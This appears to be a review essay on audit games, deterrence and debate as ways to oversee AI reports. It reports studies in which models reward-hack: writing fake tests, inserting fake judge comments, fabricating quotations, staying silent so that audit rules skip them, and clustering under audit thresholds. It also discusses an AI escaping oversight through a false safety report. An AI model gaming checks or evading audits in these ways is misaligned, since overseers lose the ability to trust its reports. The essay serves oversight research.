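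A harsher penalty wouldn't reduce lying here, because the rate of lying depends on the judge's costs. It would only let the judge audit less. The judge can do much better by publicly committing to audit slightly more than 10% of reports. The AI then does best by never lying, and the judge's average cost falls from £100 a report to about £10. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe an inspector who commits in this way as a leader.

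Once the AI is honest, auditing it wastes money. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (Jaag, 2026) makes this point about a regulator who uses audits to keep producers' reports truthful. A regulator who expects the truth has no reason to pay for a check after the report arrives, so the audits have to be an enforceable commitment. If the AI foresees that the judge will skip them, the threat of an audit won't deter it from lying.

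A promise to audit at random is also hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the auditor is keeping it, as Pollrich (2017) notes in *Mediated audits*. A judge who keeps a promise to audit each report with 10% probability will still audit none of 20 reports about 12% of the time, so 20 unaudited reports in a row don't prove that the judge broke the promise.

One solution is to hand the audits to someone whose pay depends on doing them. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government that delegates tax audits to a manager, with a simple incentive scheme based only on publicly visible totals, can do as well as if it could fully commit. If the government keeps control of the audits, committing to the same totals doesn't work as well.

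Some models have an equilibrium in which commitment isn't needed. In Glazer and Rubinstein's persuasion game, the listener can follow the best announced rule without being bound to it, and neither side has a reason to deviate. But the game also has many equilibria that are worse for the listener, and there is no obvious reason to expect the players to reach the best one.

An AI developer should find it easier than a tax office to commit to carrying out audits. A program can draw the audits at random and run them automatically, and an outsider can inspect the program. If the developer has already paid for the checks, skipping them saves nothing. The commitment is harder to keep when each check takes an expert an afternoon and the expert has found nothing wrong for months.

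Even a committed inspector can run out of checks. In a classic game by Dresher, which von Stengel generalises, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods. The smallest case has one inspection, two periods and one chance to cheat. Suppose the penalty for cheating equals the gain from it. If the inspector inspects in the first period, the inspectee can safely cheat in the second. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save the inspection for the second.

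The published version, von Stengel's *Recursive inspection games* (2016), considers an inspector who commits to the same random schedule in advance. The inspectee then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A judge with five checks for a day's reports therefore shouldn't let the AI find out when the fifth has been used. It is safer to collect all the reports before randomly choosing which ones to check.

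### Audits against the worst equilibrium

When many parties submit reports, the same audit rule can sometimes lead to either widespread honesty or widespread lying. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) looks for rules that work well even if the parties settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor.

In their model, applicants for a benefit report which category they belong to, and higher categories receive more money. The auditor announces an audit probability for each category. The average payoff from a particular lie doesn't depend on who tells it, so everyone faces the same best lie. Applicants who would receive more by telling the truth than by telling the best lie are honest. Those who would receive less all lie, and they all claim a category that gives liars the highest average payoff.

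This can make the outcome change abruptly as the audit rate rises. In one example, half of the applicants deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2, and falsely claiming 2 carries a penalty of 4. An applicant who deserves 1 but claims 2 expects 2 − 4p, where p is the audit rate, so lying is profitable only if p is below 25%. Just below that rate, all of these applicants lie and the auditor's payoff is about 0.25, while just above it everyone is honest and the payoff is about 1.88. At exactly 25%, applicants who deserve 1 are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie. No audit rate is therefore best in this example, and the auditor can only choose a rate slightly above 25%.

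A hard budget creates a similar threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants. If all of them claim the higher payment, keeping the audit rate above 25% takes more than 250 audits. If they are honest, only 500 claim it, and just over 125 audits are enough. With a budget of 150, everyone could be honest, in which case the auditor can check 30% of high claims, or everyone could claim the higher payment, in which case the auditor can check only 15%. Das and colleagues prove that no audit rule can rule out the second outcome unless the budget exceeds 250.

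This could matter for AI because many reports may come from copies of the same model. If a change in training or instructions makes one copy start lying, the others may start at the same time, leaving fewer audits for each lying copy. An audit budget that seems ample while the reports are honest could then be too small.

Das and colleagues show that an auditor with a fixed cost per audit and no hard budget gains nothing by waiting to see how many applicants claim each category before choosing the audit rates, provided two conditions hold. First, a single applicant must be too small to affect the overall distribution of reports. Second, penalties must rise no faster than payments in percentage terms, which is the case when the penalty is a multiple of the payment plus a fixed fee.

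The reason is that applicants respond only to the audit rates they end up facing. Under an adaptive rule, the threat of different rates can steer applicants away from a bad equilibrium, but it can't create an equilibrium that no fixed set of rates would support. Under the second condition, a fixed rule can get as close as the auditor likes to the best result without such threats. Fixed rates can still differ between categories, so the result doesn't support auditing every kind of report at the same rate. It also doesn't apply to a single AI that writes all 40 claims in a report, since that AI controls the whole distribution.

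The best rule for the auditor may also allow some lying. In simulations where most applicants really belonged to the highest category and audits were costly, letting everyone claim that category was cheaper than enforcing honest claims. That may be sensible for small benefit payments, but it doesn't help with an argument in which every claim must hold.

### Future dealings in place of fines

Food banks and non-profit organisations often can't fine anyone, but they deal with the same people repeatedly. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) study a planner who gives one item to one of K parties in each of T rounds. Each party reports how much it would benefit, and the planner wants to give the item to the party that would benefit most. The planner can audit the winner afterwards but can't take the item back, and can punish a party only through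 how it allocates later items.

Auditing winners at a fixed rate leads to either many audits or a large loss from misallocated items. The paper's adaptive method keeps the total loss at most proportional to K², regardless of the number of rounds. The expected number of audits over T rounds is at most proportional to K³ log T.

The deterrence condition roughly explains where the logarithm comes from. Suppose an AI writes T reports in a row, can gain V by lying in any of them, and earns V from each future report as long as no audit has caught it. With r reports still to come, an AI that is caught loses rV, so the judge needs to audit with a probability of only 1/(r + 1). The judge must always audit the last report, because the AI then has no future earnings to lose. Adding these probabilities gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T, which grows like log T. The judge makes about 7.5 audits on average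 for 1,000 reports, and about 14.4 for a million.

The planner's problem is harder than this because the planner starts without knowing how often each party should win. It has to estimate this from reports that the parties may be distorting. The method lets other parties flag estimates that look biased, and Dai and colleagues prove that flagging them is in those parties' interest. The bound includes the factor K³ as a result. With ten parties and 1,000 rounds, K³ log T is about 6,900, far more than the number of rounds, so the bound is useful only with few parties or very many rounds. Dai and colleagues also extend the method to audits that are noisy or that the parties can partly manipulate.

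Whether an AI has future rewards to lose depends on how people train and use it. A model that writes one report and is then shut down may have no stake in later reports. A developer could create that stake by training the model on long series of reports and withholding all later rewards once an audit catches a lie. That would reproduce the incentive during training, but the model might behave differently if it expected no more reports.

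### What carries over to AI

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely and poorly rewarded behaviour less likely. A developer could give a reward of 1 for an accepted lie and −63 for one that an audit catches. At p = 1/64, the average reward for lying is then zero, and any larger penalty makes it negative. The developer doesn't need to fine or imprison anyone, and the model doesn't need to know the audit rule in advance.

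However, learning from rare penalties is slow. In a batch of 64 lies, the audits have a 36% chance of catching none. Training on such a batch would make lying more likely, even though the penalty is large enough in theory. A larger penalty doesn't help with batches that contain no caught lies, and it makes the rewards in the other batches more erratic. Frequent checks with moderate penalties may therefore teach honesty better than rare checks with huge ones. Becker's crime statistics show a similar pattern, though for a different reason.

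Audits can also punish an honest AI. Suppose the judge makes five checks, each of which wrongly rejects a true claim 1% of the time, and imposes a penalty of 7V if any check fails. An honest report then fails about 5% of the time and loses 0.34V on average. If honest work earns less than that, the AI does better by writing nothing. Even if it earns more, the AI has a reason to avoid true claims that a checker might misjudge. Honest mistakes cause the same problem, because the penalty applies to any false claim, whether or not it was a lie.

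Requiring a second check before any penalty would cut the chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim from 1% to 0.01%, and the average loss to about 0.0035V, if the two checks err independently. Only failed claims need a second check, so this adds little work. It helps much less if both checkers share a misconception. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) covers false alarms in inspections over time, but Das and colleagues leave noisy audits as an open problem for their model.

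An AI can respond to audits by becoming vague instead of honest. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a sender decides how much to reveal to an audience whose members can each choose to verify the information. When verification becomes easier, the sender does best by revealing less, because strong statements attract more scrutiny. An AI might similarly replace "the scheme raised wages by 4%" with "the scheme appears to have helped some workers". A judge can counter this by giving no credit for claims that are too vague to check, but has to decide how specific a claim must be.

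The most basic doubt is whether an AI weighs gains against losses at all. Training may leave a model with habits that don't follow the rewards exactly, or with goals nobody intended. Becker argues that his approach only requires people to offend less when detection or punishment increases, not to have perfect knowledge or calculate instantly. Reinforcement learning may require even less, since it can favour honest behaviour without the model calculating anything. But this applies only to situations similar to those in training.

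An overseer who is unsure only of the size of V can add a safety margin. Jaag sets the audit probability at (V + δ)/(V + L), which keeps lying unprofitable as long as the true gain is below V + δ. With L at nine times V, a margin of half of V raises the audit rate from 10% to 15%.

No margin is large enough if the AI has a goal that the overseer hasn't thought of. An AI that could permanently escape oversight by getting one false safety report accepted might have a V far larger than any penalty in training. Deterring it would then require an audit probability close to 1, so the judge would again have to check nearly everything that matters. Penalties therefore seem best suited to routine work, where the likely reasons for lying are modest and the overseer roughly knows what they are.

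## Experiments on how models respond to audit rules

Judges who spend their few checks on the claims that the AI itself calls important can find that this backfires, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They ask a language model a question, then ask it to rate from 0 to 1 how much each factor, or part of the input, influenced its answer. A factor might be a number in a maths problem or a paragraph of a text. To test a rating, they change that factor, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. A factor's influence is the probability that changing it alters the answer.

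The study estimates each influence from three changed versions, so the estimate for a factor whose true influence is 0.5 can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Testing every factor took about 14,000 queries per model, so a judge with a limited number of queries would have to choose which factors to test.

For each factor tested, the model loses the square of the difference between its rating and the measured influence. Write p for the rating, Δ for the true influence and n for the number of changed versions. The average loss is

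(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The first part is the model's own error, and the second is measurement noise, which the rating can't affect. If each factor has a fixed chance of being tested, the model therefore does best by rating truthfully. But if the judge tests factors in proportion to their ratings, a truthful model still loses a little to noise at every test, while a model that rates everything 0 is never tested and loses nothing.

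### The hiring example

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a manager must choose between two candidates for a job that requires punctuality and strong qualifications. Candidate A, a White man, is punctual but has only three years of experience in the field. Candidate B, a Black woman, has five years of experience but arrives five minutes late. When asked who is more likely to be hired, the model picks A. It rates the influence of the candidates' identity at 0.1, their behaviour (the lateness) at 0.7, the job requirements at 0.9, qualifications at 0 and the wording of the question at 0.3.

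Tests would show that changing the job requirements or the wording always changes the answer, and that no other factor affects it. The true ratings are therefore 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The table shows the model's expected loss if the judge can test one factor.

| Report | Test follows the ratings | Each factor equally likely to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| The truth (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| The model's ratings (0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0, 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
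| All zeros | 0 | 0.40 |

The model's ratings add up to 2, so its 0.7 rating for behaviour is tested 35% of the time, with a penalty of 0.49 each time. A model that isn't sure what influenced it can avoid such penalties by rating everything 0. When every factor is equally likely to be tested, rating everything 0 is the worst of the three reports.

Telling the truth does as well here as reporting all zeros, which is what Zhang and colleagues say a rational model would do. The two tie because the influences are all exactly 0 or 1, so there is no noise to avoid. If changing the job requirements or the wording altered the answer only half the time, reporting all zeros would be strictly better, because it would still lose nothing while a truthful model would lose 0.083 on average.

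Giving the model a bonus for each tested factor that it had rated above 0 doesn't solve the problem. The model can then get a higher reward by overstating the influence of factors that had none, as long as the squared error stays below the bonus. With Zhang and colleagues' bonus, the model in the hiring example would rate the influence of both identity and qualifications at about 0.39.

### Reserving some audits

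The remedy is to reserve a share α of the audit budget, called a floor, and spread it over all factors regardless of the ratings. The rest can still follow the ratings. This doesn't increase the audit budget, and the model can no longer avoid every test by staying silent.

They prove that truth beats complete silence once α is large enough. Let c be the noise on each factor, m the number of factors and S the sum of the true influences. Truth has the lower expected loss when

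α × ΣΔ²/m > (1 − α) × ΣΔc/S.

The left side is the penalty for silence under the floor, and the right side is the extra noise for a truthful model in the tests that follow its ratings. In the original hiring example the right side is zero, so any floor is enough. In the version with influences of one half, the condition is 0.1α > 0.083(1 − α), so the floor has to exceed 45% of the budget. Using ten changed versions per test instead of three would lower this threshold to 20%, but each test would use more than three times as much of the budget.

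A 10% floor was enough in almost all of Zhang and colleagues' cases, presumably because most influences were close to 0 or 1. A judge with noisier measurements might need a much higher floor.

The theorem compares truth only with complete silence, but a model can also distort only part of its report. In the earlier version with influences of one half, with a 50% floor, the model's expected loss is 0.058 if it tells the truth and 0.067 if it stays silent. But if it tells the truth about everything except identity, which it rates at 0.1 instead of 0, its expected loss falls to 0.056, because the false rating draws some tests away from the noisy factors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover partial distortions, though truth beat every one they tried numerically once the floor reached 10%. Only a rule that ignores the ratings and gives every factor some chance of a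 test makes truth the unique best report in every case.

### From a simulated optimiser to real models

Zhang and colleagues first tested the incentive on a program that searches for the report with the highest expected score. They gave it influences measured in 4,000 cases of five commercial models answering questions from four standard test sets. When audits were based on the ratings, the program rated 36.9% of factors as zero although they had some influence, and reported the other 63.1% truthfully.

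The program seems to have reported only zeros, and those 63.1% were probably the factors that had no influence, for which zero is the truth. This fits the result with the bonus, where the program exaggerated exactly 63.1% of factors. The zeros may partly reflect how the program settled ties, since reporting zero is no better than reporting the truth when every influence is 0 or 1. The program was fully truthful when audits ignored the ratings, and truthful about 98% of the time with a 10% floor. Two other standard scoring rules gave similar results.

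The researchers then offered the five models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always chose to stay silent if audits followed the ratings and to tell the truth if they didn't. But the prompt also told them to pick the option with the highest expected reward. This tests whether a model can find the largest number in a list and follow an instruction. It provides little evidence about whether a model would work out such a strategy for itself.

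In another version, the models saw the audit rule but not the rewards, and had to infer the best choice. They adapted much less, even though they were told that factors rated 0 were "essentially never audited". Over repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, the models shifted somewhat towards silence when audits depended on the ratings. The effect was clearer in 20-round games with the two strongest models, but Zhang and colleagues treat these results only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

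This is not very reassuring. A score mentioned in a prompt has no lasting effect on a model, so we have little reason to expect the model to pursue it hard. Training with the same reward could still teach the model to stay silent.

Models also leave out important factors when nobody has given them a reason to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read that Helen had failed the maths part of a job interview and John had excelled, and answered that John was good at maths. Changing the candidates' genders altered its answer, but it had rated the influence of identity at 0. An audit that followed the ratings would never have tested that influence. Another model named one paragraph out of ten as the basis for its answer, although changing any of the ten altered it. A floor can catch such mistakes whether or not the model is behaving strategically, which is perhaps a better reason to use one today.

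### A trader and a risk manager

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested audits of claims that one AI makes to another. One GPT-4.1 agent, the Trader, proposes a financial trade, and another, the Risk Manager, accepts or rejects it. The Trader can attach four claims in a fixed format: the purpose of the trade, whether its risk is within the limits, whether its exposure to price changes is within the limits, and how confident the Trader is. It also adds a short explanation. The Risk Manager audits each proposal with probability q, checking one to four of these claims against the facts.

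In an "explanatory equilibrium", agents keep giving honest, partly checkable reasons because those reasons may be checked and silence is penalized. Under its rules, the Risk Manager penalizes silence by rejecting borderline trades that come without claims, unless the figures are comfortably within the limits.

About half of the trades were borderline but allowed. Without claims, the Risk Manager approved about 9% of these when it never audited and none when it always did. With claims, it approved more than 96% at every audit rate. Fewer than 1% of approvals in this comparison were for trades that broke the limits. The two sides' combined payoff, after deductions for audits and explanations, was also much higher with claims.

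| Chance of an audit (q) | Combined payoff with claims | Combined payoff without claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.07 |

Attaching claims helped a lot, but the experiment was set up so that allowed trades would usually fail without them. The table shows no sign that audits helped. Results were just as good when audits were rare or absent, and more frequent audits mainly added cost.

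Bańka and Chudziak nevertheless credit the threat of audits with keeping the Trader honest. They varied the Trader's gain from an undetected lie and its loss from a detected one, while keeping the audit rate q at 0.3. Even if every audit exposed the lie, the deterrence condition would fail at their standard setting (gain 1, loss 2) and by a wide margin at their high-temptation setting (gain 2, loss 1). A Trader that cared only about its payoff should have lied in both, yet bad trades made up only 0.2% and 0.4% of approvals, respectively. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4.1 rarely tried to cheat, whatever the payoffs. All of these tests used the same audit rate, so they can't show the effect of strong temptation without audits.

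The conclusion that checking one claim works as well as checking four has a similar problem. The rate of bad approvals was about 1% or less in both cases, but 26% of the four-claim audits failed and none of the one-claim audits did. If each failure came from at least one false claim, checking one of the four at random should have caught a false claim at least a quarter of the time, so at least 6.5% of the one-claim audits should have failed. The single checks may have missed inconsistencies that appear only when two claims are compared. Whatever the reason, the one-claim results are weak evidence for deterrence because none of those audits failed.

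Other experiments with prompted models also suggest that the situation affects behavior, but not always through the risk of getting caught. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Grok 3 contributed 16% of the time on its own and 100% of the time under a manager who saw every contribution and could punish free riders. However, the agents with a manager could also talk to each other, and in a separate test, talking without a manager raised Grok's rate to 95%. A manager made Qwen Plus contribute more often, but the model kept breaking its promises.

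*CheatBench* (2026), which measures cheating by AI agents, found that telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but didn't reliably stop it. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less than the others. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when one sentence was changed to ask agents to demonstrate their ability instead of beating the best chess programs.

### Training under partial audits

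Experiments that train models are better evidence about incentives, because the reward changes what the model does. They also show why some audits are necessary. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers, its training record looks the same as it would if those answers were right, so studying the record cannot reveal the errors.

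They demonstrated this with a very small model that had to replace the digits in a sequence. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that got those two right. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They then audited accepted answers and adjusted the training to steer the model away from the errors they found. This raised the share of correct answers to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The model could cheat by copying the wrong answer in the prompt, so a few audits probably revealed most of what there was to learn.

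Random audits were much less successful in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A four-billion-parameter model learned to solve programming problems, but could also pass by supplying its own fake tests. About a quarter of its answers were cheats when the audits began. Late in training, after random audits of a third of the accepted answers, the share had risen to between 46% and 56%.

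This was predictable from the deterrence condition. An accepted answer earned 3.5 points, an honest failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. With a one-third chance of an audit, cheating earned about 1.5 points on average, more than an honest failure. On a second task, random audits with a penalty too small to deter cheating failed again, though this was tested in only one run. A much larger penalty suppressed cheating on that task, but the models ended up 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than with the researchers' preferred method.

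That method first audits the problems on which the fewest answers passed, because training reinforces a successful cheat most strongly there. On the programming problems, it brought cheating close to zero with about half as many audits. However, it still needed to score a caught cheat lower than an ordinary failure. When the two scored the same, cheating spread to problems on which more answers passed, which this method audits last.

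In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared rare, severe penalties with frequent, mild ones. They trained a small Qwen model with rewards from a proxy reward model, which imitates a better judge of answer quality. An audit replaced the proxy score with one from stronger reward models, and fined the answer if the proxy score was much too high. The researchers varied the chance of an audit and the size of the fine but kept their product constant. Two other AI models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training.

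| Chance of an audit | Relative size of fine | How often the judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

If only the expected fine mattered, the last two rows should be about the same. The rare, huge fines made training erratic because a few fined answers dominated each update. This supports the earlier suspicion that frequent, moderate fines work better, at least for a model of this size. More frequent audits also expose the model to more of the better scores, which could improve its answers even without deterrence. To test this, Wang and colleagues audited 5% of answers without fines. The judges preferred the trained model 68.0% of the time, compared with about 71% at the same audit rate with fines. The better scores therefore seem to explain about a third of the gain at that rate.

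The same study shows how far training can move a model towards whatever its checker rewards. It used two reward models, neither of which checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and the other to displays of diligence. Nobody told the Qwen model being trained what either one rewarded. When trained with the first, it invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% of tests, up from 83%. When trained with the second instead, it did so in only 17%, but left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10%.

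Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that a model had learned to avoid audits. In one set of runs, they audited an answer only if one of two reward models scored it much higher than the other did. Using a method that tax researchers use to detect people who report incomes just below a threshold, they found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the audit threshold. Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference could still be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2% to 7.6%. The model also did not escape audits overall, since the share of answers audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. But the model had fewer than two billion parameters and had trained for only 600 steps. Longer training against a predictable rule would give a more capable model many more chances to learn to stay just below the threshold.

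## Experiments on debate with checkable evidence

An opponent can point out a flaw, but the judge still needs a way to tell a real flaw from an invented one. In the proofs about debate, an oracle determines whether the flaw is real. In experiments, the judge may get a few pixels of an image, a quotation that a program has verified, some code to trace by hand, or only the debaters' word. How much debate helps seems to depend heavily on which of these the judge gets.

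### Pixels and verified quotations

Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018, using pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI players saw the whole picture, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. The players couldn't alter the pixels, so every move gave the judge some ground truth. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels of the digit, and 88.9% of the time when the players chose the six. With four pixels, its accuracy was 48.2% when they were random and 85.2% when the players chose them, so four chosen pixels helped the judge far more than six random ones.

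Later experiments used a long story instead of a picture, and quotations instead of pixels. The judge had to answer a hard multiple-choice question about the story without reading all of it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't improve accuracy, but a comparison condition with extracts that other people had picked from the story did. In a follow-up study, adding a second round of arguments didn't help either.

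Results improved when debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate before human judges, who chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard a single "consultant" who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters and a program that marked which quotations appeared in the story. AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had only the question, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

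A verified quotation shows that the words are in the story, but a debater can still misinterpret them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling. One debater says they are missionaries and quotes a character's plan to have many children on a new planet. The other says they want money and quotes the grandfather boasting about his fortune. Both quotations are genuine, and the judge has to decide what they prove without seeing the pages around them.

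Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama model to win debates like this one. This raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single consultant to be persuasive brought no such improvement. They also showed the judge two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and a single consultant. Much of debate's advantage in this setting therefore came from the judge seeing both sides, each with its own quotations, and less came from the rebuttals.

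### The trouble with the single adviser

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 with help from AI advisers that cited reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single adviser. The single adviser is a weak baseline, though, because it lied half the time.

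The second result combines two large and opposite effects. Accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the single adviser argued for the truth, and fell from about 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. An adviser that argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time would leave people better informed than debate did, if they trusted it equally in every case. Debate's advantage is that the judge doesn't need to know how honest the adviser is.

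Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to evaluating these methods by the judge's accuracy. A judge who believed everything an AI said would be very accurate if the AI usually told the truth, but would provide no oversight. They instead measure how much better an AI scores with the judge when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log scores is about 0.29.

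The researchers tested this on 100 school maths problems, giving a calculator to the debaters but not the judge. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage of the methods tested. They also note that in most of the hidden-story studies, a judge who reads a debate gets more information than one who answers alone, and it isn't obvious how to adjust for this.

The gains became inconsistent when no information was hidden from the judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), from a team at Google DeepMind, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate still beat a consultant who argued for a randomly assigned answer, but it didn't reliably beat a judge who answered the question alone. If the judge can already see everything relevant, debaters can help only by pointing out something the judge has missed.

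### When a critic's claim leads to a test

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI solves a programming-contest problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark that requires inferring a rule from example grids. A critic says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the discussion, and judges whether the solution is right. The researchers know the answer from hidden tests, but the judge can't run anything and has to work through the code or the grid by hand.

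They compared this with a version in which only the solver defended its answer. They scored judges with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. They also had Claude Opus review the transcripts to see whether judges who reached the right verdict had checked anything themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Right verdicts with real checking, no critic | Right verdicts with real checking, with critic |
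|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the last two rows, the gains are too small to distinguish from zero. Those judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and their critics recognised wrong solutions no better than the judges did. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell which of these problems mattered more. No person checked the reviewer's labels, though a fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be an artefact of the labelling.

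One transcript shows debate working as its inventors hoped. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, or answer "No" if no such tree exists. It rejected s only if s was below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, found no error, and accepted the program. When a critic said the lower limit was wrong, the judge tried a new case, n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have answered "No". It built a tree instead, and the judge rejected the program. Neither debater had run this test, and the judge did it by hand.

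The same kind of claim did not help gpt-oss-20B. A program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1, and the critic pointed to that input. In a table, the judge wrote that the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. The program had no such rule, and running it once on zero would have settled the dispute in a second, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

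Critics also invent errors more easily when nobody runs the code. They wrongly objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of programming problems, compared with under 2% of puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can look convincing, while a false rule for a puzzle usually conflicts with the examples in front of the judge. In one case, the critic left out a line that updated a counter and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the solver pointed to the missing line, the critic repeated the mistake.

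A critic helps less when the judge is better at checking. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge in the first row with the larger model that had written the solutions, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7.3 points. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The score with debate stayed at about 84 throughout, while the score without a critic rose towards it.

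Extra computation doesn't explain the gain in the first row. The critic's opening statement alone raised the judge's score to 84.6, using about 31,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem. When only the solver defended its answer, the judge scored 69.2, using about 38,000 tokens. The judge scored barely higher with two independent solvers each defending an answer than with one.

The ground truth can also be wrong. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of failing solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to errors in the benchmark, and found at least one problem in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, which is ten days, but its test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge agreed, so all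 three were marked wrong.

### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Most of these studies gave debaters no reason to learn the judge's weaknesses, but training does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition maths problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The judge had no access to the true answers, and its verdicts were the only measure of correctness in the reward. In one version, the model (Alice) submitted solutions without a critic. In another, a copy of the model (Bob) criticised each solution and earned more reward the less the judge believed Alice.

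Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. She used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and added comments written as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included these fake comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell from its peak of 72.6%.

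With Bob, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap without any ground truth. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability. Someone training a model on a task with no known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't tell when to stop.

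Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to bluff by routinely making up quotations, claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and writing in bold and capital letters. The weakened judge was easy to sway. Debate still slowed the decline in its performance. Giving Alice a reply helped further, nearly restoring the accuracy the normal judge had achieved with a single critique, though her replies were also full of capitals and accusations.

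The judge had the problem and Alice's solution, so a text search could have exposed a fabricated quotation from either one. Khan and colleagues gave their judges this kind of search, which takes almost no computation. It would not have exposed the arithmetic errors that Bob made up when the researchers told him to mislead the judge, but a calculator could have caught many of them.

The normal judge had its own weaknesses. In early runs without a word limit, it favoured longer critiques, so Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left Bob little room to explain a subtle error. Instructions alone had much less effect. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and another told him to attack them as strongly as he could, but after training he behaved the same way under both.

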